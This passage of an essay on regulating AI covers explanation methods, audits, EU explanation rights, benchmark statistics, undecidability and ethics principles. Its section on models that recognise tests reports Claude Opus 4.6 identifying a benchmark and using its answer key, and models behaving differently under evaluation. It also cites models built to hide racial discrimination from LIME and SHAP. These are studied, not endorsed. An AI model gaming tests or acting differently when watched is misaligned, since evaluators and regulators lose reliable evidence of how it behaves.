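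The first premise would rule out much more than the regulation of AI. No court can inspect a recruiter's brain, and people often do not know why they made a decision. In a 2005 experiment by Petter Johansson and colleagues, participants chose the more attractive face from pairs of photographs. The experimenters then secretly swapped the pictures and asked for reasons. Most participants did not notice the swap and explained a choice they had not made. Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues argue that people worry about opaque algorithms partly because they wrongly believe they understand how other people decide (reported by Young, 2022, for the British Psychological Society).

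Some philosophers infer that demanding more transparency from machines than from people is an unfair double standard. The law holds both recruiters and companies responsible by looking at what they did, what records they kept and whether their stated reasons stand up. An employer may break discrimination law by using a rule that disadvantages women, even if nobody intended the result. A court then has to examine the rule's effects and the employer's justification for it, which it can do whether a manager or a model applies the rule.

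The comparison is weaker in other respects. A recruiter who fears a fine or dismissal may behave better, but a model cannot fear either, so sanctions can work only through the vendor that retrains the model or the employer that stops using it. Giving reasons also motivates people to be consistent. Once a recruiter has said that she rejected someone for lack of experience, colleagues can criticise her if she later hires an equally inexperienced candidate. A model is under no such pressure when a separate program attaches the same reason to its score.

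Human and algorithmic decisions also differ in scale. A prejudiced recruiter harms the applicants he or she sees, and they can apply elsewhere. If fifty employers buy copies of one model, an applicant it misjudges may lose all fifty jobs. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, defend a double standard in certain situations, and the risk of correlated mistakes is one reason to take their position seriously.

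Copying also helps regulators. An auditor can give a model ten thousand invented CVs overnight, change one detail in each and run them again. A recruiter given the same test would get tired, remember the earlier versions or guess its purpose.

The first premise is therefore false as a general claim, though it may hold for particular duties. Bans and comparisons of selection rates do not need explanations. Explanations matter more when a regulator has to predict how a system will behave in unfamiliar conditions. Grieman and Early imagine an image classifier that separates tigers from polar bears by the colour of the background. It might be right 95 per cent of the time and still call a tiger in the snow a polar bear. Someone who knew that the classifier relied on snow would expect this mistake, but could not predict it from the accuracy figure alone.

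### Explanations produced after the fact

When developers cannot read a model directly, they often use a second program to explain its outputs afterwards. Two common methods are LIME and SHAP.

To explain why an applicant scored badly, LIME creates many altered versions of the CV, for instance by deleting a job or a qualification, and records the model's score for each. It then fits a simple weighted sum to these scores, giving more importance to the versions closest to the original. The features with the largest weights become the explanation, for example that a gap in employment counted strongly against the applicant.

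SHAP divides the difference between an applicant's score and a baseline score among the applicant's features. It calculates how much the score changes as the features are added one at a time, then averages each feature's changes over every possible order.

Such an answer can mislead. Suppose a model deducts 20 points from applicants who have both a career gap and little experience, and nothing from those who have only one of the two. SHAP adds the two factors in each possible order and averages the results. It attributes the whole deduction to whichever factor it adds second, so each factor averages 10 points. These figures are calculated correctly, but they don't show that the deduction depends on the combination. An applicant would naturally conclude that filling the gap would recover 10 points, when it would recover all 20.

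Explanations of this kind are always simplifications, because an account that matched a large model in every case would be as hard to follow as the model itself. Tran notes that different methods can also give contradictory explanations of the same output, and that they pick out correlations rather than causes. Dishonest vendors can exploit the methods too. Dylan Slack and colleagues showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020) that the altered inputs often look unlike real data. They built models that discriminated by race on real cases but behaved harmlessly when they detected altered inputs, so the explanations didn't reveal the discrimination.

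These methods can still expose mistakes that an accuracy score does not reveal. The inventors of LIME deliberately trained a poor classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using photographs in which only the wolves stood in snow, and LIME highlighted the snow. An auditor can treat such a result as a lead and test it, for example by pasting a husky into a snowy scene. It is much riskier to accept the explanation as proof that a model is fair.

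### What interpretability adds

Interpretability researchers try to avoid the weaknesses of LIME and SHAP by studying the model's internal calculations. In one technique, they train a second network to break the model's internal activity into recurring patterns, known as features. A feature may become active whenever a text mentions a particular city, for instance, or contains an error in computer code. Researchers can then strengthen or suppress the feature to see whether this changes the output, which gives better evidence of causation than correlation alone.

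In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at Anthropic used related methods to trace how one of the company's Claude models added 36 and 59. One part of the calculation estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, its reply described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. A chatbot's description of its own reasoning is also text that training has made likely, and it may not match the calculation.

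An auditor with such tools could search a hiring model for features that respond to signs of an applicant's sex, suppress them and see whether the ranking changed. A change would be strong evidence that the model used the information. If the auditor found no such feature, the model might still be using the applicant's sex in a form the search missed. The Anthropic researchers reported that their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. In 2026 Tran still described the most advanced models as only partly knowable, even to their developers.

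The second premise is therefore too strong if it means that nobody knows anything about why these models act as they do. But interpretability research cannot yet explain a model completely enough for a regulator to certify that it contains no unlawful criterion.

### What auditors can learn from queries, weights and records

How much an auditor can learn depends on what the vendor must provide. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that all auditors should have at least black-box access, which lets them send a system inputs they choose and see the outputs. This access reveals no trade secrets directly, it is cheap to repeat, and the same audit works after the vendor replaces the underlying model. It also yields direct evidence of the system's behaviour, whereas biased training data only suggest that the finished tool may be biased.

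Cen and Alur propose treating such an audit as a statistical hypothesis test. An auditor might submit pairs of CVs that are identical except that one has a male first name and the other a female one. Suppose the two scores differ in 100 pairs and the man's CV scores higher in 65 of them. If the tool favoured neither sex, a result at least this favourable to men would occur by chance in about two of every thousand such audits. The starting assumption that the tool is fair works like a legal presumption, and the auditor bears the burden of disproving it. A law could reverse the burden by presuming bias until the vendor produced enough evidence against it.

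An auditor who can only send queries will find only the problems those queries test for. The test with first names would miss a model that ignores names but penalises career gaps. Cen and Alur add that queries cannot reveal what developers intended or whether they followed good practice. Auditors with further access can learn some of what queries miss.

| Access | What an auditor of a hiring tool can do with it | What may remain unknown |
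|---|---|---|
| Queries | Compare scores for invented applicants | Whether customers receive the same model; which untested details matter |
| Queries plus the model's internal probabilities | Detect small preferences that do not change the final ranking | Where the preferences come from |
| Weights | Suppress features, calculate the effect of tiny changes in the input, check that the audited model is the one on sale | What the developers knew and intended |
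| Records | Examine training data, earlier test results, design decisions and past rankings of real applicants | Why the model gave a particular score |

Records may be more useful than weights in a discrimination case, because they could show that the vendor's staff had found a bias against women and released the tool anyway. Studying the weights could not reveal this. Cen and Alur think that full access to the development process is often unnecessary, partly because auditors cannot design a new procedure for every system.

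The EU's AI Act takes a similar graduated approach. Article 74 gives the authorities access to the documentation and training data of high-risk systems. They can demand source code only if they need it to assess compliance and other checks have proved insufficient. Article 78 limits their requests to data that are "strictly necessary". Tran objects that the Act does not define this phrase, so companies can try to resist disclosure by claiming trade secrets.

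### Legal rights to an explanation

Audits help regulators, but a rejected applicant may want to know why they were rejected. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Under Article 15, people subject to such decisions can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers disagreed for years about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation, because the regulation uses the word "explanation" only in a non-binding recital.

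The Court of Justice of the European Union settled the main question in February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her creditworthiness too low. The agency would not explain the rating properly, citing trade secrecy. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the agency had actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, since she could not be expected to understand it, but the agency might satisfy the requirement by telling her to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result.

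The ruling addresses the obstacle Loomis faced. A company that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the company's interests against the individual's. National law cannot rule out disclosure in advance for every case involving a trade secret.

Complexity is also less of a barrier to explanation than it seems. A lender can change an applicant's recorded income, run the model again and report whether the answer changes. That report will be true even if nobody understands the model's weights. But it is narrow, because hundreds of other changes might also have reversed the decision, and a company may report one that sounds harmless. LIME explanations raise a harder legal problem because they only approximate the model, and so may not describe the principles that the company "actually applied".

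The GDPR right generally depends on the decision being fully automated, although the Court ruled in 2023 that a credit score can itself count as a decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Article 86 of the AI Act covers more of the decisions that people make with the help of AI. It applies to most of the Act's listed high-risk uses, including hiring, where a decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where EU law does not already provide such a right. An employer would have to disclose, for instance, that it interviewed only the twenty highest-ranked applicants, and say which qualifications it was looking for. The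 wording does not require the employer to trace a score through the model's layers.

### Explaining a model and justifying a decision

An accurate explanation of what caused a model's output may not justify the resulting decision, which requires reasons that make it lawful and defensible. For example, if an employer proves that its tool rejected a woman because she had taken two years off to care for a child, the employer has explained the rejection, but that explanation would probably help her win a case against it.

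An employer can also justify a decision without explaining the model. If a hospital rejects an applicant for a nursing post because she has no nursing licence, that reason is sound whatever the software calculated. A post on Verfassungsblog, a constitutional law blog, recommends this approach for public administration. Officials who use AI should give citizens the same kind of ordinary-language reasons they already owe them, and the agency should remain fully responsible for the decision however it was made. According to the post, demanding mathematical transparency instead would miss the purpose of the duty to give reasons.

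Officials and employers may follow the score and think of a respectable reason later. Courts already face this problem with human decisions, and they can ask whether the hospital hired other applicants without a licence, or whether anyone looked at the applicant's qualifications before rejecting her. These questions are useful only if a person considered the case. When software discards a CV before anyone has read it, the employer has no separate reason to offer, so it has to defend the model's criteria or the model's results across all applicants.

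## What tests and mathematical proofs can show a regulator

An employer can defend a hiring model by its results only after the model has judged real applicants, so a regulator that wants to act sooner has to rely on tests. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of research on AI testing, points out that the EU's AI Act uses benchmarks in several key provisions. Critics object that a model can pass a benchmark and still cause harm. Some also cite theorems that they think rule out any reliable way of checking AI.

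### Crash tests and the missing theory

Stanovsky and colleagues compare benchmarks with crash tests. A car that protects its passengers in a crash at 100 km/h should also protect them at lower speeds. Engineers can predict this without testing every speed because they know what causes the damage. The force on the car equals its mass times its deceleration (Newton's second law, F = ma), and a slower car has less speed to lose. At 50 km/h, it has a quarter of the energy it has at 100 km/h.

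Their case against benchmarks runs roughly as follows:

1. To approve a product in advance, a regulator needs tests that predict how the product will behave in use.
2. Tests can predict this only if someone has a theory of what causes the product's behaviour.
3. Nobody has such a theory for deep learning models.
4. Therefore, no test can assure a regulator in advance that a deep learning model is safe.

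They point out that models often pass a benchmark by exploiting accidental patterns in the data, without having learned the task. As a toy example, suppose developers want a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests, and every dangerous request in their training examples happens to contain the word "help", while no harmless one does. Training rewards any rule that separates the two groups, so the chatbot can learn to refuse any request containing "help".

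| Request | Correct response | The toy model's response |
|---|---|---|
| "Help me build a bomb" | Refuse | Refuses |
| "What is the capital of France?" | Answer | Answers |
| "Help me with my homework" | Answer | Refuses |
| "How do I build a bomb?" | Refuse | Answers |

If the developers write the benchmark the same way they wrote the training examples, it will contain only requests like those in the top two rows, and the model will score 100 per cent. Adding ten thousand more requests of the same kind would not lower the score. Anyone who could read the model's rule would foresee both mistakes, but a real model's rule is spread over billions of weights.

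Stanovsky and colleagues tested how much small changes to a prompt affect the safety scores of real models. They wrote 20 versions of each of 160 dangerous requests from AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark based on laws and company policies. The versions differed in details such as capital letters or the phrasing of the instruction. They collected 35,200 answers from 11 open-weight models with 7 to 70 billion weights. Depending on the version, the safety score varied by at least five percentage points for most of the models, and by as much as 20 for Mixtral 8x7B. Qwen2-7B gave advice on smuggling cocaine in reply to one version of a request and refused another version.

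The experiment shows that a score based on a single wording is unreliable. It is weaker evidence against testing in general, because a tester can vary the wording and report the average and worst results across many versions. *Bounding the Black Box* cites the same experiment as proof that benchmarks can certify unsafe systems, but proposes better statistics in response. Whether better statistics can succeed depends on whether prediction always requires a theory of causes.

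### Drugs that work for unknown reasons

Regulators can judge whether a drug works without knowing how it works. Doctors have used general anaesthetics since the 1840s and have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for decades, although scientists still cannot fully explain how either works. Regulators approve drugs mainly on the evidence of clinical trials, in which researchers randomly assign patients to take the drug or not and compare what happens to the two groups. Because chance alone decided who took the drug, a large difference between the groups is good evidence that the drug caused it.

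Stanovsky and colleagues anticipate the comparison with drugs and cars. They accept that these products remain dangerous to some degree, but argue that when one causes harm, scientists correct their causal theory and regulators adjust the rules to match, whereas deep learning offers no such theory to correct. Their example of failed advance regulation is thalidomide, a drug marketed for morning sickness that caused severe birth defects in thousands of infants.

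The history of thalidomide supports the other side at least as well. After the disaster, American law required manufacturers to prove safety and efficacy through more rigorous trials, but not to explain how their drugs worked. In 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration approved thalidomide for a complication of leprosy, under strict controls to keep it away from pregnant women. Researchers did not identify the protein through which it damages embryos until 2010, so the agency had managed a known danger for twelve years without knowing its mechanism.

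Medicine is therefore a counterexample to the general claim that advance approval needs a causal theory. But trials may not work as well for AI. A tablet keeps the same composition after approval, whereas a vendor may update a model every few weeks. Human bodies are also similar enough that testing a drug on a few thousand patients provides evidence about millions, while the requests people type into a chatbot vary enormously. Even drug trials miss rare side effects, so regulators keep collecting reports after a drug reaches the market.

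### What a clean test record proves

Random sampling can limit a failure rate without any theory of the system that fails. Suppose a model fails on a fraction p of all requests, and a tester draws n requests at random and independently. The chance of seeing no failure at all is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

To find the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible, statisticians usually set this chance at 5 per cent and solve for p. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p. So −np ≈ −3, which gives:

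p ≈ 3 / n

By the rule of three, if a model passes n independent tests without a failure, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. If the true rate were higher, the model would pass all n tests less than one time in twenty. The rule applies to light bulbs as well as neural networks. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), a paper on certifying AI agents, traces such bounds back to 1934.

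The expected number of failures is the failure rate multiplied by the number of requests. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) uses this formula as a first approximation for language models. A popular chatbot may handle a billion requests in a short time, so even a very small failure rate can produce many failures.

| Tests passed without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures still possible per billion requests |
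|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 3,000 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 0.0000003% | 3 |

Whether 3,000 failures are tolerable depends on what the failures are. An employer could accept 3,000 badly formatted CV summaries, but no regulator would accept that many sets of working instructions for a biological weapon.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applied this reasoning to eight widely used sets of AI safety tests. One of them, AdvBench, contains 520 harmful requests. If a model passes them all, we can say with 95 per cent confidence that it fails no more than about once in 174 requests. A model that fails once in every thousand requests would still have a 59 per cent chance of passing all 520. Reducing this chance to 5 per cent would take about 3,000 tests, but the largest of the eight sets has only 2,100.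 For a model that fails once in every hundred requests, 299 tests are enough. Kaur therefore rejects the view that safety benchmarks are nearly worthless, and concludes that they are adequate for common harms but far too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

Tests are more useful for regulating hiring tools than frontier models, because a tool that disadvantages women will normally do so often enough for a modest sample to reveal it. With 10,000 CVs from each sex, an auditor can measure the gap between men's and women's selection rates to within about 1.4 percentage points.

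The calculation assumes that the tests are independent, and many are not. Developers often produce a benchmark by rewording a smaller number of basic requests, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. If m is the number of versions of each request and ρ is the correlation between their results, a standard correction is:

effective number of tests = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

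With 25 versions of each request and a correlation of only 0.1, AdvBench's 520 requests would provide about as much information as 153 independent ones. Companies rarely publish the figures needed to make this correction. Anthropic's report on Claude 2, for example, gives four harmful results among 328 prompts, but the testers collected five answers to each prompt. Kaur points out that readers cannot work out what share of the 1,640 answers was harmful, which is the rate that matters to users.

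A developer who adjusts a model and retests it on the same questions until it passes may only have selected a version that got lucky. If each of 20 unsafe versions has a 5 per cent chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 64 per cent. Stanovsky and colleagues regard this selection as the main reason even realistic benchmarks fail, and they note that it happens with hidden test questions too. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) adds that test questions can leak into training data, which makes benchmark scores unreliable evidence for laws to depend on. An independent body could reduce both problems by keeping its questions secret and using new ones for each attempt.

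Skilled testers can also learn more from each attempt. In red teaming, experts try to provoke harmful answers and change their approach after each refusal. Kaur imagines a campaign that succeeds against 90 per cent of dangerous models and 10 per cent of acceptable ones. An acceptable model is therefore nine times as likely as a dangerous one to withstand it. A fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts to provide equally strong evidence about a harm that occurs once in a thousand requests. But Kaur's success rates are invented. To measure real ones, a laboratory would have to run the same campaign against a model known to be dangerous and one known to be acceptable, and almost no laboratories report such results.

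### Real cases that the tests left out

The rule of three applies only to the kind of case that the testers sampled. A vendor might test a hiring tool on thousands of CVs from British graduates and sell it to a hospital that recruits nurses from abroad. Engineers call this difference between tested and actual cases distribution shift. Kaur uses an extreme example to show that a clean test record then guarantees nothing by itself. All of a model's failures may belong to a type of case that hardly ever appears in the tests but makes up almost all of the model's real use.

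A milder example shows why more testing does not help. Suppose 99 per cent of real applicants resemble the test cases and 1 per cent do not. In the worst case the tool fails on every unfamiliar applicant, so:

failure rate in use ≤ (0.99 × limit from the tests) + 0.01

The limit on the overall failure rate is about 1 per cent after a million clean tests, and still about 1 per cent after a billion. The only way to lower that limit is to learn something about the unfamiliar applicants, either by testing the tool on them or by knowing why it scores people as it does. Stanovsky and colleagues are right about the value of a theory here. An engineer who understands crashes knows that a car's weight matters and its colour doesn't. Nobody can say with the same confidence which differences between two groups of CVs will affect a neural network's scores.

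Kaur measured how far benchmarks differ from ordinary use by comparing two of them with 9,089 real requests to chatbots. By two measures of textual similarity, the benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real requests. The difference is partly deliberate, because the designers wanted to imitate attackers rather than ordinary users. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that researchers could use to check whether the designers succeeded.

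One solution is to sample from real use. An employer could try a hiring tool on a few hundred vacancies while recruiters independently read every CV, and rely on it more widely only if the results were good. Such a trial exposes some applicants to the tool's mistakes, and its results become outdated as applicants learn what the tool rewards. Sampling is also little use against attackers, who deliberately search for the rare wording that works and may then share it with thousands of others.

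### Models that can recognise a test

In 2015 American regulators announced that Volkswagen had programmed its diesel cars to detect emissions tests and run their pollution controls fully only during those tests. Understanding the theory of combustion did not protect regulators from this deception, because the laboratory results were genuine but the cars behaved differently on the road. The EU later added emissions tests on public roads.

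Language models can learn to distinguish tests from real use without anyone programming them to. Researchers call this evaluation awareness, though the term need not imply consciousness. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) describes a case Anthropic reported in March 2026. During a test of web research, Claude Opus 4.6 inferred from the style of the questions that they came from a benchmark, worked out which one, found the answer key and used it.

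The evaluation differential is the rate of some behaviour in tests minus its rate in real use. In a hypothetical example, a model acts deceptively in 5 per cent of tests, and the highest acceptable rate is 10 per cent. If the differential is −20 percentage points, the model acts deceptively in 25 per cent of real cases, although it passed. No number of further tests of the same kind would reveal this. Pooling test results with results from real use would not be enough either, so a regulator has to measure the rate in each setting and compare the two. With equal numbers of tests and real cases, a model that behaved well in every test and badly in every real case would have the same average as one that behaved well half the time in both.

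Some conclusions from tests hold even if a model behaves very differently elsewhere. If a model designs a dangerous weapon during a test, it is able to design one. A regulator can therefore rely more safely on a test that reveals a dangerous ability than on one that suggests the model rarely misuses it.

Several teams measured evaluation awareness, the ability of a model to tell tests from real use, in 2026. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 records of conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. They scored the models by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real case. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. The scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6, and the newest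 model from each of the three leading American developers scored higher than its predecessors.

Smaller open-weight models did worse. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, tested 37 of them on 500 conversations, and only 24 did better than chance. The best scored 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people in an earlier study. Some of this ability came only from recognizing exam-like formatting. On prompts where that formatting no longer indicated a test, the best score fell to 0.622.

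Both studies asked models to classify text, which does not show that models think about testing when nobody asks. Evidence from inside the models suggests that some do. According to figures that Vishwarupe and colleagues collected, Anthropic found internal signs of test recognition in about 26 per cent of problems from a standard coding benchmark and in less than 1 per cent of real conversations. Models seldom mention this recognition, so an inspector who reads only their answers would miss most of it. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) could distinguish tests from real requests by the internal activity of all six models they studied, but at least 93.9 per cent of each model's answers contained no sign that it had noticed a test.

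A model may recognise a test without behaving differently. Nayan and colleagues gave 35 models 200 harmful requests, each in its original form and in four other framings. Only 21 of the 140 comparisons showed a statistically significant change. On average, the models complied with 18.0 per cent of the original requests, 13.2 per cent when the prompt mentioned that a grader would assess the answer, and 12.2 per cent when it described the situation as real. Both statements made the models more cautious by similar amounts, whereas models that behaved well only for examiners should have complied more often when they believed the situation was real.

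These averages hide large differences between models. Qwen2-7B complied 30 percentage points more often when a request was described as hypothetical. The number of significant changes also depends on how the answers are marked. There were 21 when a language model judged the answers, but only one when they were marked by keyword search.

Other experiments found that awareness of being tested made models look safer than they were. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that when Anthropic suppressed internal features of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that respond to fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more. Bharadwaj summarises work by the company Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute in which newer open-weight models mentioned being tested more often, which raised their measured safety. But *The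 Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* reports that models sometimes comply more readily with harmful requests when nothing real seems to be at stake, in which case a test would make them look more dangerous than they are.

Regulators would be taking a risk if they ignored the problem because the average effects are small. The models in Nayan and colleagues' study were mostly small, and the frontier models whose failures would matter most are better at recognising tests. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to assess one frontier model because the model remarked on being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable. Training a model to stop making such remarks would not solve this. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained models to write code in a slightly different style during tests.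 After the researchers had removed every detected mention of testing from one model's reasoning, its use of that style still differed by 7 percentage points between tests and real use, and a smaller model's differed by 65 points.

When a hiring tool only scores CVs, invented CVs may look unlike real ones, and the tool may score them differently for that reason alone. An auditor can check for this by mixing real, anonymised CVs into the test and comparing the results.

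### Why no program can check every program

If sampling leaves gaps, a regulator might prefer a mathematical proof that a system will never do something forbidden. A result in computer science limits what such proofs can achieve. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually finish or run for ever. If such a predictor existed, someone could write a program that runs the predictor on its own code and does the opposite, looping for ever if the prediction is "finishes" and stopping if it is "runs for ever". The predictor would be wrong about that program.

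In 1953, Henry Rice extended the result to properties that depend only on what a program computes, not on how it is written. By Rice's theorem, if some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program has it.

Suppose a regulator had a checker that could determine whether any given program would ever delete an employer's records. The proof shows that any procedure of this kind could be used to solve the halting problem.

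1. Take any program M and any input i.
2. Write a new program that runs M on i in isolation, so that M cannot affect anything outside, and then deletes the records if M finishes.
3. The new program deletes the records if M finishes on i, and otherwise never does.
4. The checker's verdict on the new program therefore reveals whether M finishes on i.

Since M could be any program and i any input, the checker would solve the halting problem. Turing proved that no algorithm can do this, so the checker cannot exist. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) uses this theorem to show that no procedure can decide, for an arbitrary AI model, whether all its outputs satisfy a given standard of acceptable behaviour.

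*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a program that looks for an even number greater than two that is not the sum of two primes, and opens a safe if it finds one. Goldbach's conjecture is the unproven claim that no such number exists, so anyone who certified that the program would never open the safe would have proved the conjecture.

Pérez-Acle also shows that the difficulty of checking compliance depends on the rule. If a program breaks a prohibition such as "never open the safe", someone who watches for long enough will see it happen, but watching can't show that it will never happen. A duty such as "answer every customer eventually" is even harder to check. An observer can't confirm compliance, and can't confirm a breach either, because an unanswered customer may still get an answer tomorrow.

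Real computers have limited memory, and a regulator can limit how long a program runs. With a time limit, anyone can check a program on a given input by running it until the time is up. But Pérez-Acle proves that, for some programs, an always-correct checker must take nearly as long as the limit itself. Similarly, *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) surveys proofs that checking even simple properties of common neural networks can become impractically slow as the networks grow.

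These results concern the worst case. Großmann doubts that anyone can guarantee good behaviour in open-ended conditions, but accepts that the results do not mean every restricted system is hard to check. In Pérez-Acle's simulations of 2.2 million random programs, the obstacle to checking came from programs designed to defeat the checker and was not typical of the rest.

### Systems built to be checked

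The theorems support the claim that no procedure can certify every AI system, but not the stronger claim that nobody can certify any AI system. In 2009, for example, a research team completed a proof that the code of seL4, the core of an operating system, does what its specification requires. Rice's theorem rules out a method that would do the same for every program, but the team needed a proof for only one, which they had designed with the proof in mind.

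Melo and colleagues recommend this approach for AI. They start with components that provably have a desired property and combine them only in ways that preserve it, so every resulting system has the property too. For instance, a layer of an ordinary neural network always finishes its calculation after a fixed number of steps. A network with a hundred such layers must also finish, so the halting problem does not arise.

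Checking every possible input to such a network would settle any question about its outputs, but there are too many inputs to check in practice. A 1,000-character CV, with each character stored in 8 bits, can take 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ forms, a number with more than 2,400 digits.

A filter is far more practical. Melo and colleagues place a second program, the judge, after the model. The system releases any output the judge approves and replaces any other with one known to be acceptable. A vendor could add a filter that changes every "reject" from a hiring model into "refer to a recruiter". A programmer could then check a few lines of code, without understanding the model's weights, and prove that the system never rejects anyone automatically.

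Agents need an additional safeguard because they act repeatedly, using the results of one step to choose the next. A guarantee about each step does not ensure that the process will end, or that a series of acceptable steps will have an acceptable result. Melo and colleagues propose forcing the system into a final state after a fixed number of steps, so that the judge always has a finished result to examine.

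The weakness of this method is that someone must write the judge, which is easy for "never reject an applicant automatically" but very hard for "never give dangerous advice about chemistry". A judge for dangerous advice would probably have to be a trained model itself, with an error rate that testers could only estimate by sampling. Fairness between men and women is difficult for another reason. It concerns the pattern of scores across many applicants, which a filter that checks one score at a time cannot detect.

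Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, also recommends that systems supply their own proofs, but bases this on a less convincing theorem. The Kolmogorov complexity of a piece of data is the length of the shortest program that produces it. Hasan shows that beyond some level of complexity, a fixed set of axioms can never prove that a particular case both complies with a policy and exceeds that level. Hasan concludes that no fixed verifier can certify all complex cases that comply. This does not follow, because only the complexity is impossible to prove, and a regulator does not need to prove it. If a policy requires a car to keep 50 metres from the vehicle in front, an inspector can check the distance however complicated the traffic is. Hasan's recommendation that each output should carry a proof of compliance is still useful, because checking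 a proof is usually much easier than finding one.

### Who has to prove what

Rice's theorem is a serious obstacle for a regulator that must accept any program a company submits and determine for itself whether the program is safe. It matters much less if the company must supply a proof of safety, because the regulator then only has to check the proof and refuse any system without a valid one. Pérez-Acle says such a regulator needs a checkable list that includes every program the law requires it to admit and excludes every program the law requires it to refuse. The list can leave out some safe programs, and Pérez-Acle proves that every reliable list must. The regulator will refuse those programs, although the companies that wrote them can often avoid this by rewriting them in a form that is easier to check.

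The burden of proof matters just as much when the evidence is statistical. Suppose a law allows a chatbot to give harmful answers to at most one request in a thousand, and the chatbot has passed 520 independent tests without a failure. The true rate could still be as high as one in 174. If the provider has to show that the chatbot complies, the product stays off the market until it has passed about 2,500 more tests. If the authority has to show a breach, it has no evidence of one, and the chatbot can remain on sale.

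How much evidence a regulator should demand depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be, and Kaur derives a simple rule for this from decision theory. Suppose releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the regulator initially considers an unsafe model and an acceptable one equally likely. The tests should shift the odds towards safety by a factor of 100. If an unsafe model gives harmful answers to 1 per cent of requests and an acceptable one to half as many, this takes 915 tests in a row without a harmful answer. If the unsafe model's rate is 0.01 per cent, and the acceptable one's is still half that, it takes about 92,000. For still rarer harms, testing becomes too expensive, and Kaur recommends that developers say so openly and rely on other evidence.

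Under the AI Act, the burden of proof passes from the provider to the authorities once a system conforms to a harmonised standard. If a standard only required passing a test of a few hundred fixed prompts, a provider could meet it with almost no evidence about rare failures, and the authorities would then need much stronger evidence to take the product off the market.

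## The case against governing AI by ethical principles

A regulator can test a product only after someone has decided what it must do. Ethical guidelines for AI were an attempt to settle this through agreed principles such as fairness, transparency and human control, with developers left to work out the details. Some critics say AI development lacks the institutions that made principles work in medicine. Others say the principles are useless and waste effort, and still others say companies adopt them to keep lawmakers away.

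### What doctors have and developers lack

Medical ethics rests on four principles: respect the patient's choices, do good, avoid harm and treat people justly. AI guidelines have gained some credibility because their principles closely resemble these. Mittelstadt argues that the principles work in medicine because of the conditions surrounding them, and that four of those conditions are missing from AI development.

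The first difference between medicine and AI development is that medicine has a common aim. Doctors and patients both want the patient to get well, and doctors have a fiduciary duty to put the patient's interests first. By contrast, an employer buys a hiring tool to save time, an applicant wants a job, and the vendor's managers answer to shareholders. If removing a bias would delay the product's release, nobody at the company has a professional duty to take the applicants' side. Hospitals also need money, and private companies develop many drugs, but Mittelstadt argues that strict regulation stops them from putting profit ahead of patients.

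Doctors also share norms they have developed over a long time, often after scandals. The American Medical Association's code of 1847 stressed the doctor's duty to do patients good, and later versions gave more weight to patients' choices. Nazi experiments on prisoners led to the Nuremberg Code of 1947. AI developers come from many fields and have no shared history of this kind. The codes of their largest professional bodies, the ACM and the IEEE, are short and theoretical. Developers are also further from the people they may harm. A surgeon usually sees the result of a mistake, but an engineer who chose the training data for a hiring tool may never learn that the choice kept someone from getting a job.

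Medicine also has proven methods for applying its principles. A surgeon deciding what to tell a patient can follow the hospital's consent procedure rather than reason from the idea of autonomy, and an ethics committee can advise on hard cases. But a developer who reads that a hiring tool must be "fair" has to decide alone whether this means interviewing equal shares of men and women or something else. Mittelstadt points out that agreeing on a principle does not justify the specific requirements people derive from it, so each step from principle to requirement needs its own defence. Researchers have devised ways to bring values and affected people into the design process. These methods organise the discussion, but they cannot build a value into a product or show how well the product reflects it. They also cost money, and academics have tried them far more than companies have.

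Finally, a negligent doctor can lose the licence to practise, and the patient can sue. A programmer expelled from the ACM can keep working, because few countries require programmers to have a licence.

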